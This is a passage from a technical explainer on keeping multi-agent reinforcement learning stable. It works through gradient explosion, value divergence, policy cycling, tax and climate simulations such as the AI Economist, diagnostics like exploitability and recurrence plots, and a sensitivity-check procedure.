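Feng and colleagues tested this on a team with three roles: a verifier decides whether the team has enough information, a search agent looks for more, and an answer agent writes the reply. In one experiment, each role had its own copy of a model with 7 billion parameters. Under the shared baseline, the norm of the search agent's gradient rose above 80 and then became an invalid number. The team also learned to avoid calling the search agent at all. An ablation separated the effects of the mean and the standard deviation, and its results follow the same order as the factors in the example:

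| Statistics used for agent k | Factor in the example | Average search accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group deviation | 4.6 | 28.0% |
| Own mean, group deviation | 2.8 | 39.1% |
| Group mean, own deviation | 1.6 | 42.9% |
| Own mean, own deviation | 1 | 43.8% |

The formula can't fully explain the explosion. In a group of N attempts, no reward can be more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. The shared baseline can therefore raise the average squared gradient to at most N − 1 times what it would be if every advantage were 1 or −1. The search experiments used groups of five, so the baseline could at most double the typical size of the gradient. The gradient passed 80, so it must also have grown for another reason, most likely because the poorly scaled updates had pushed the policy into a region where gradients are large.

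Across all settings, Feng and colleagues report relative gains of 5.6% on mathematics, where average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.8%, and 15.2% on search, where it rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. Most of the 5.3-point gain on search comes from the run that collapsed. In the other three search settings, the average gain was about 1.8 points. Per-agent statistics therefore seem to protect mainly against rare but severe failures, with a modest benefit otherwise. They also don't show which agent deserves credit for a success, which Feng and colleagues list as a remaining source of instability.

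### What each remedy does to the numbers

Gradient clipping, one of the usual remedies, caps the size of each update. In the two-state example, this makes w grow linearly instead of exponentially, but does not stop the growth. With a cap of 1 on the gradient, w grows by at most 0.1 per update and reaches 11 after 100 updates. Dividing the squared error by the square of the current estimate, a simple form of value normalisation, slows the growth further, and w reaches 4.1 in the same number of updates.

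Weight decay adds −cw to the update, which makes w shrink if c is above 0.8. This doesn't make the estimate less accurate here because the correct weight is zero. But in a single state that gives a reward of 1 in every round, the true value at γ = 0.9 is 10, and weight decay with c = 0.8 would lower the learned value to 1/(0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 1.1.

Layer normalisation allows a much weaker penalty. It rescales the outputs of a network layer to a standard mean and spread for every input. In the example, w grows because state 2's feature is twice as large as state 1's. Rescaling both features to 1 makes the target 0.9w, so w shrinks, but the learner can no longer tell the states apart. Real layers have many units, so rescaling them loses little information.

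Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, prove a general version. Let x and x′ be the normalised features of a state and its successor, each of length at most 1, and let v be a disturbance in the final layer's weights. The disturbance feeds back on itself in proportion to

$$\gamma(v\cdot x)(v\cdot x')-(v\cdot x)^2\le\frac{\gamma^2}{4}\|v\|^2$$

The bound holds whichever policy collected the data. At γ = 0.9 it is about 0.2, so a weight penalty slightly above 0.2 is enough for the final layer. If the network is wide enough and the other weights have a similar penalty, value learning then converges without a target network or a replay memory. A penalty of 0.2 would lower the value of 10 to 3.3, so Gallici and colleagues advise using the penalty sparingly. In their experiments, layer normalisation alone stabilised learning on every problem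 except one designed to cause divergence.

The algorithm also avoids stale data by learning from many copies of the environment running in parallel instead of from a large memory. Combined with a simple sum of the agents' individual values, it beat QMIX in a fast version of StarCraft and averaged about 24 out of 25 points in two-player Hanabi. These are cooperative tasks, however, and the convergence proof covers a single agent in an unchanging environment.

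### Why the policies can still cycle

In Matching Pennies, agents cycle even if they know every value exactly and no value is ever larger than 1. Clipping or rescaling the gradients only changes how strongly each agent reacts to the other's policy, and so does replacing the regulariser in follow-the-regularised-leader. These changes may alter the shape of the cycles and how fast the agents move around them, but they don't move the policies towards the equilibrium.

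| Remedy | Weight w after 100 updates in the two-state example | Effect on cycling in Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | Closed loops |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | 11 | Closed loops, sometimes slower |
| Value normalisation | 4.1 | Closed loops at a different speed |
| Target network, refreshed every 100 updates | 1.8 | None, because the game has no future values to estimate |
| Layer normalisation (both features set to 1) | 0.37 | No inward pull |
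| Weight decay of strength 1 | 0.13 | Damps the cycle only if it acts on the policy |

Weight decay is the partial exception. If an agent's only parameter is its log-odds z, a penalty of strength c adds −cz to the learning equation, exactly as an entropy bonus of that strength would. In a policy network, the penalty affects the log-odds only indirectly, through the weights, so its damping effect is harder to predict. In a value network, it restrains the estimates but doesn't pull the policy towards an even split. Even a penalty that acts directly on the log-odds can be too weak to make the equilibrium stable; in Shapley's game, c would have to exceed 1/6.

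## How do simulation builders keep learning stable, and how can they check that it is?

Builders of large simulations usually can't calculate how strong a penalty has to be, as one can in Shapley's game. They instead control the order in which agents learn and how fast they learn, and then test the result. Simulated tax systems are a well-documented example.

### A tax planner and its taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trained a government and four or ten taxpayers in the same simulated economy. The taxpayers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. At the start of each 100-step tax year, the government sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, and each taxpayer receives an equal share of the revenue. Taxpayers are rewarded for after-tax income and penalised for effort. The government is trained to maximise a measure of social welfare,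 such as equality multiplied by productivity.

Each change in the tax rates changes the taxpayers' rewards, while both sides are exploring at random. Untrained taxpayers may also learn to do nothing, because most actions take effort and few bring income. High taxes make this more likely.

Zheng and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. The first has no taxes, and the penalty for effort rises gradually. This phase lasts 50 million steps according to the paper's text, but 25 million according to its list of settings. The second phase lasts a billion steps. A cap on the tax rates rises over the first 27 million of them. The cap goes from 10% to 100% according to *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project. The government also starts with a strong entropy bonus, which makes early tax rates close to random. The bonus weakens over the first 50 million steps.

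Besides damping the government's learning, this bonus exposes taxpayers to random tax rates. Because taxpayers observe the current rates, they learn how to respond to many different schedules. When the government starts to optimise, they have already learned reasonable responses to rates it has not yet tried, which brings the government's problem closer to single-agent learning. The 2020 paper calls the government's entropy bonus necessary for good outcomes.

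Zheng and colleagues tested the method in a one-step economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax. The learned tax rates and welfare closely matched those under the formula, but each taxpayer's best choice in that economy doesn't depend on what the others do, so the match provides little evidence about instability among taxpayers. In the full economy, equality times productivity was 12% higher under the learned tax than under the Saez tax with four taxpayers, and 8.6% higher with ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the welfare ranking of the tax systems depends on the welfare measure chosen.

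### Letting one side learn more slowly

The taxpayers also learned faster than the government, nominally by a factor of thirty. They made 40 updates per batch of experience at a learning rate of 0.0003, while the government made 4 at 0.0001.

A small model shows why this can help. Let x be the deviation of labour from its equilibrium and y the deviation of the tax rate:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\kappa(y+2x)$$

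Here κ is the government's learning speed relative to the taxpayers'. If the tax is slightly too high and labour has not yet responded, the government gains by raising it further. Once labour has fallen by the same amount (x = −y), the government gains by lowering the tax. The eigenvalues sum to κ − 1 and multiply to κ, so the equilibrium is stable exactly when κ is below 1. Deviations die out without oscillation at κ = 0.1 and spiral outward at κ = 2.

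This works because the taxpayers settle whenever the tax stays fixed, and because their best response changes smoothly with the tax. With the effort costs in the one-step economy, halving the take-home wage reduces a taxpayer's best amount of labour by about 24%. In Matching Pennies, the best response instead jumps from one action to the other. If Column learns at speed κ and Row at speed 1, the eigenvalues are ±i√κ, so the agents still circle the equilibrium, but more slowly.

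General guarantees for such leader-follower learning are limited. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), earlier results mostly cover cases where learning starts near a solution, the follower is short-sighted, or learning is centrally coordinated.

### Later tax simulations

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, replaced the trained networks with a language model that plays both the government and up to 100 workers. The model's weights stay fixed, and it adapts by reading the history of earlier choices and results in its prompt. Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year:

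| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

After a tax change, workers needed about 120 steps to adjust, which fits the plateau from 128 steps onwards. However, runs with short tax years were also much shorter overall, so their lower welfare could partly reflect less experience.

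The prompt also affected welfare. It told the government to try new tax rates and to return to the best ones found so far. With both instructions, welfare reached 84.9% of the optimum. It fell to 77.9% without the first instruction and to 63.0% without the second. The government has to stop experimenting at some point, just as agents explore less when their entropy bonus falls.

Competition between governments adds a source of instability that slowing a government's policy changes cannot remove, because its rivals are learning too. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several economies whose governments compete for capital. A government loses φ percent of its capital each year for every percentage point its capital tax is above the average. Guo and colleagues raise φ from 0 to 1 over the first thousand episodes,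 so the economies start out almost separate. Each government also keeps its policy fixed for several steps while households respond.

With five economies, the method reached the 300-year limit in all 20 evaluation runs. Independent PPO averaged 297.2 years, with a margin of error of 5.9 years, so these results don't show a clear difference between the two. Of the four methods, the one with the shortest average survival, 275.9 years, had the highest output, and Guo and colleagues' method had the lowest. An economy survives as long as its capital, household assets and inequality stay within set limits, so it can survive even if its policies cycle. The 20 seeds vary the evaluation rather than the training, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

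Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*, measure convergence more directly, by tracking how far the government and households each are from their best response (explained below). They hold the government fixed while households learn towards a best response, then update the government, and repeat. Based on ablations, they attribute better convergence to these alternating updates. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025) also reports faster convergence for the leader, and less variation across 30 runs, in standard test problems with large populations of followers.

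### A climate negotiation with a known answer

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry in a competition to design negotiation rules for a simulated world economy. Under the entry's rules, countries make conditional offers, such as cutting emissions by 40% if the global average cut reaches 40%. The mechanism selects the largest set of cuts that satisfies all the conditions.

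They first tried the competition's learning algorithm on a game with only two countries. Without an agreement, each country cuts emissions by 30% and their combined payoff is 1.442. With conditional offers, cuts of 60% become an equilibrium, with a combined payoff of 1.496. The learners ended up at about 1.47, roughly halfway between the two payoffs. In earlier work, a much simpler learning rule had quickly found the optimum.

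Heitzig and colleagues suspected two causes: the algorithm treated emission cuts of similar size as unrelated actions, and each country was learning while the others changed their behaviour. A country that improves its offer gains nothing until the others have learned to accept it.

They also tried making the countries temporarily altruistic. Each country's reward $r_i$ became

$$r_i'=(1-\alpha)\,r_i+\alpha\,\bar r$$

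where $\bar r$ is the average reward and α falls to zero before the last third of training. At α = 1 all countries share one goal, so the conflict that drives cycling is absent. The hope was that they would stay near the cooperative outcome as α fell, but final rewards did not improve significantly.

Their results in the full climate model were mixed, and they chose not to use them as evidence. They could see the need for caution because the two-country test, where the best outcome is known, had revealed a shortfall. In the full model, where the best outcome is unknown, the same shortfall could easily be mistaken for a finding about climate negotiations. The one-step economy provided the same kind of check for the AI Economist.

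### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

Agents in team tasks often react strongly to small changes in what they observe. A Lipschitz constant limits this. A policy has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two states s and s′,

$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\|_1\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

so a small change in the state can change the action probabilities only slightly.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that observation errors of size at most ε then change a policy's value by at most 2Lε/(1 − γ)², if rewards lie between −1 and 1. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 at γ = 0.9, where values lie between −10 and 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which is the full range of possible values, so it guarantees nothing.

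They also prove that a smooth policy can be nearly optimal if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state. Their proof uses the logit formula that entropy regularisation produces to turn the optimal values into a policy. An entropy bonus can therefore make a policy smoother across states as well as more random within each state.

Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is impractical, so Bukharin and colleagues penalise the largest change they can find near each observation o:

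$$R(o)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\pi(o)\big)$$

Here D measures the difference between the two outputs, for example by KL divergence. A few gradient steps find a harmful disturbance δ, and the policy then learns to react less to it. But this search adapts to the policy, as an opponent would, and training became unstable. The remedy is to calculate how the disturbance will respond to a change in the policy and include that response in the gradient.

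They tested the method, named ERNIE, on four traffic lights, adding it to two existing algorithms. With one of these, COMA, the average rewards were as follows (higher is better):

| Test condition | COMA alone | With the penalty | With the penalty and anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | −94.0 | −83.1 | −78.4 |
| Slight observation noise | −108.1 | −84.7 | −86.4 |
| Strong observation noise | −113.2 | −101.4 | −102.5 |
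| Changed car speed | −108.5 | −91.7 | −91.7 |

The penalty helped in every condition, but much of its advantage was already present without any disturbance. Under strong noise, the full method lost more reward than COMA alone (24 points against 19), though it still ended with a higher reward. Anticipating the disturbance helped only under training conditions. Bukharin and colleagues say it also helped under slight noise, but their figures show the reverse, and the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. With the other algorithm, ten training runs gave clearer evidence of stability, because the method improved the worst runs and made no difference to the best.

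*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its own, newer training method with ERNIE and other methods. The newer method performed better both with and without attacks.

None of this damps the cycle in Matching Pennies, because that game has no changing observation and the penalty R is always zero. Limiting sharpness is more promising where agents respond to a changing environment. In the earlier model of delayed punishment, for example, halving the sharpness of the institution's response doubled the delay at which oscillation began.

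### Four measurements of a training run

Rudd-Jones and colleagues check whether learning has settled by recording the agents' parameters after every update, discarding the early part of training, and taking four measurements.

The spread is the size of the parameters' covariance matrix. It is small if the parameters stay near one point and large if they keep moving.

The Lyapunov exponent is estimated from a single run of the learning process rather than from two copies. Each point on the path is paired with the most similar point from a different time, and the exponent measures how fast the two separate.

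A recurrence plot has learning time on both axes and a mark wherever the parameters at the two times are close. A cycle of 63 updates appears as diagonal lines 63 updates apart.

The correlation dimension describes the shape that the path fills. It depends on how C(r), the share of pairs of points within a distance r of each other, grows with r. On a loop, doubling a small r doubles C(r), so the dimension is 1. On a filled surface, C(r) quadruples, so the dimension is 2. If all the points coincide, C(r) doesn't change and the dimension is 0.

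Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners in several games, with eight seeds per game. In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover different landmarks without colliding.

| Game | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | About 0 | 0.438 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | About 0 | 0.441 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |

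Matching Pennies stands out on all three measures. Its dimension is near 1, which is consistent with a noisy loop, and its recurrence plot shows regularly spaced diagonals. The other two games are harder to tell apart. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the Prisoner's Dilemma as a fixed point and Simple Spread as a cycle sustained by noise, but the two games have almost the same exponents and dimensions. Only the spread and the recurrence plots remain to distinguish them, and the spread isn't directly comparable between games because it depends on the number and scale of the parameters.

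The exponents are also puzzling, because learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma apparently settled, yet its exponent is near zero instead of negative. Noise pushes the estimate upwards, because the method picks pairs of points that are unusually close, and these tend to be further apart later even if the path is only jittering around a fixed point.

Noise also affects the dimension, so the result depends on which distances the researcher uses. The dimension is high at distances smaller than the noise, because random jitter fills the space, and falls towards 0 at larger distances, because nearly all pairs count as close.

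Recurrence plots don't show how far a policy moves. Rudd-Jones and colleagues adjust the threshold for "close" so that the plot marks a fixed share of pairs, such as 8%. A policy that moves by 0.001 can therefore produce the same plot as one that swings between 0.1 and 0.9.

They acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to how much early training they discard and how they reduce high-dimensional data. Different neural network weights can also produce the same policy, so builders can record action probabilities for a fixed set of observations to avoid mistaking harmless drift in the weights for a change in behaviour.

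### What a flat reward curve hides

Reward is a poor measure of cycling near an equilibrium. Suppose both agents' probabilities of playing heads in Matching Pennies swing 0.1 either side of one half. The row agent's expected reward then stays between −0.02 and 0.02, which sampling noise would easily hide, and averages zero over each cycle. But at any moment, the gains each agent could make by switching alone to its best response add up to between 0.20 and 0.28 per round. If the swing is ten times smaller, this total is also ten times smaller, but the movement in reward is a hundred times smaller.

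Exploitability measures these gains. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, gives the name NashConv to the duality gap used earlier and defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of agents.

Builders of large simulations can't calculate a best response exactly, but they can train an approximate one. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) freeze one agent's policy and train an opponent against it, which is ordinary single-agent learning.

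They applied the method to agents trained with a standard algorithm for 100,000 episodes. In Leduc poker, these agents had a NashConv of 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 for agents that act at random. The trained agents lost only 0.72 per game against a strong opponent, so direct matches greatly understated how exploitable they were.

A trained response gives only a lower limit on the possible gain, so a profitable deviation may exist even if training finds none. The trained response reached 93% of the true value for the Leduc agents, but only 69% for a simple poker policy that always calls. *ApproxED* (2023) trains agents to reduce an estimate of exploitability directly, and reports better results than earlier methods in several games with continuous actions.

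If 100 households are interchangeable, retraining one while freezing the other 99 is enough to test them all. The government needs a different test because households respond to its policy. In the small tax model above, a government that starts slightly above the equilibrium tax seems to gain by raising it further if labour stays fixed, but loses once labour responds. The test should therefore let households adapt, unless their policies already respond well to the tax rates they observe.

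When agents train with an entropy bonus, it helps to measure exploitability both with and without the bonus included in the payoff. If exploitability is near zero with the bonus but clearly positive without it, the agents have settled on the softened equilibrium, and what they could still gain by changing strategy is due to the bonus. If it is positive in both cases, learning has not reached even the softened equilibrium.

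### Does a high discount factor stabilise learning or make it chaotic?

Rudd-Jones and colleagues found that cycling in Matching Pennies weakened as the discount factor γ approached 1. Geng and colleagues found that a high γ produced chaos in their two-state version of the game. γ has a different role in each experiment, so these results need not conflict.

γ affects which action is better only if the actions lead to different states, as Row's do in the two-state game. In the one-state game, every action leads to the same state, so γ would have no effect on the policies if the values were exact.

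The effect that Rudd-Jones and colleagues observed must therefore come from how the networks learn their values. One possibility is that high discount factors slow learning down. When an agent repeats the action with the highest estimate Q, the error that drives its update is

$$r+\gamma Q-Q=r-(1-\gamma)Q$$

This takes about 1/(1 − γ) times as long to settle as without future rewards, which is 2 times at γ = 0.5 and 100 times at γ = 0.99. A slower cycle has a smaller exponent per update and may not finish within the recorded period. Longer runs would help show whether the cycling had really weakened.

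Their exploration results also need careful interpretation, because parameters can settle without the agents reaching an equilibrium. When the agents stopped exploring at the end of training, the measurements indicated a fixed point. But agents that always choose the action with the highest value play pure policies, and Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, so one of the agents could always gain 2 by switching.

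### When regularisation changes the answer

Regularisation can make a simulation converge and still give the wrong answer to the question it was built for. Suppose a worker can earn 1 by working, at an effort cost of 0.4, and a government wants to maximise revenue from a tax t on that income. Without a penalty, the worker works as long as t is below 0.6, so the best tax is just under 60%. With an entropy bonus of strength η, the worker instead works with probability

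$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(0.6-t)/\eta\big)}$$

and the government maximises tP(t):

| η | Revenue-maximising tax | Revenue with the regularised worker | Revenue with a worker who has no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Just under 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.32 | 0 |

A weak penalty lowers the recommended tax because the worker sometimes stays at home even when work pays, while a stronger one raises it because the worker barely reacts to the tax. Every version has a stable solution, so convergence doesn't reveal that the penalty has changed the recommendation. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with a collapsing environment, the penalty could also determine whether cooperation was the only stable outcome.

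The logit formula was originally a description of how real people choose, so the penalty does not necessarily distort the simulation. η is part of the model if the builder estimates it from observed behaviour. But if the builder chooses η to make training converge, it is a solver setting, and the conclusions should not depend on its value.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues raise the related objection that enforcing convergence may remove dynamics that matter. If real firms or governments keep reacting to each other, a simulation that always settles could be misleading. Agents can also learn repeating behaviour because it benefits them. In the AI Economist, high-income taxpayers learned to shift income between tax years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. For example, if the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins each year and 10% above that, earning 100 coins in each of two years costs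 100 in tax. Earning 200 in one year and nothing in the other costs 60. A penalty strong enough to remove this pattern would hide a real weakness of the tax.

But a cycle in a simulation may not occur in the system it represents. If the builder freezes the agents' policies, a cycle caused by learning stops, while the taxpayers' alternation should continue because it is part of their policies. The length of a learning cycle also depends on the step size. A lap in Matching Pennies takes 63 updates at a step size of 0.1 and 628 at 0.01. To claim that such a cycle would occur in a real market, a builder needs evidence that the simulated agents adapt in a similar way to real ones. To predict the cycle's length, the builder also needs a realistic learning speed. Growth that comes only from the step size, like the outward spiral in Matching Pennies, is a numerical error.

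### A sensitivity check

A builder can test whether a conclusion depends on these choices by varying the penalty strength η, the random seed and the main constants of the environment in combination. For example, testing every combination of four values of η, three versions of the environment and ten seeds takes 120 training runs.

1. Write down the conclusion in a form that a run can contradict, such as "the fish stock survives" or "tax A gives higher welfare than tax B".
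2. Choose penalty strengths on both sides of the planned one, for instance a quarter, half, one and two times its value. If a change to the environment rescales all rewards, rescale η with them.
3. Run every combination instead of varying one setting at a time.
4. For each run, record the outcome, the exploitability with and without the bonus, and the movement of the action probabilities late in training.
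5. Freeze the policies and continue the simulation, to separate oscillation in the environment from continued learning.
6. Repeat a few runs with half the learning rate and twice the number of updates.

With ten seeds per combination, an outcome needs about a 26% chance of occurring in each run to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The builder should therefore add seeds wherever the outcomes differ.

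Using the same random seeds for two versions of a simulation can make comparisons between them more precise. If the results of each version have variance σ² and the paired results have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.8 therefore cuts the variance to a fifth of what it would be with independent seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines this design in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. Chaotic learning can remove the benefit. If differences between the two runs double every 18 updates, a difference of one millionth grows to about one after about 360 updates, and the shared seed may then no longer make the results similar.

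If learning settles at every penalty strength η and the results change smoothly, the builder can also estimate the result at zero penalty. In the lopsided version of Matching Pennies, Row's first action has probability 0.3457 at η = 0.1 and 0.3393 at η = 0.05. Extending a straight line through these values to η = 0 gives 0.3330, close to the exact value of one third, without the slow training that a tiny penalty would require. The method fails if the outcome jumps at some value of η, or if learning no longer settles when η is below some value, as in Shapley's game. In either case, the builder should report the range of η over which the conclusion holds.
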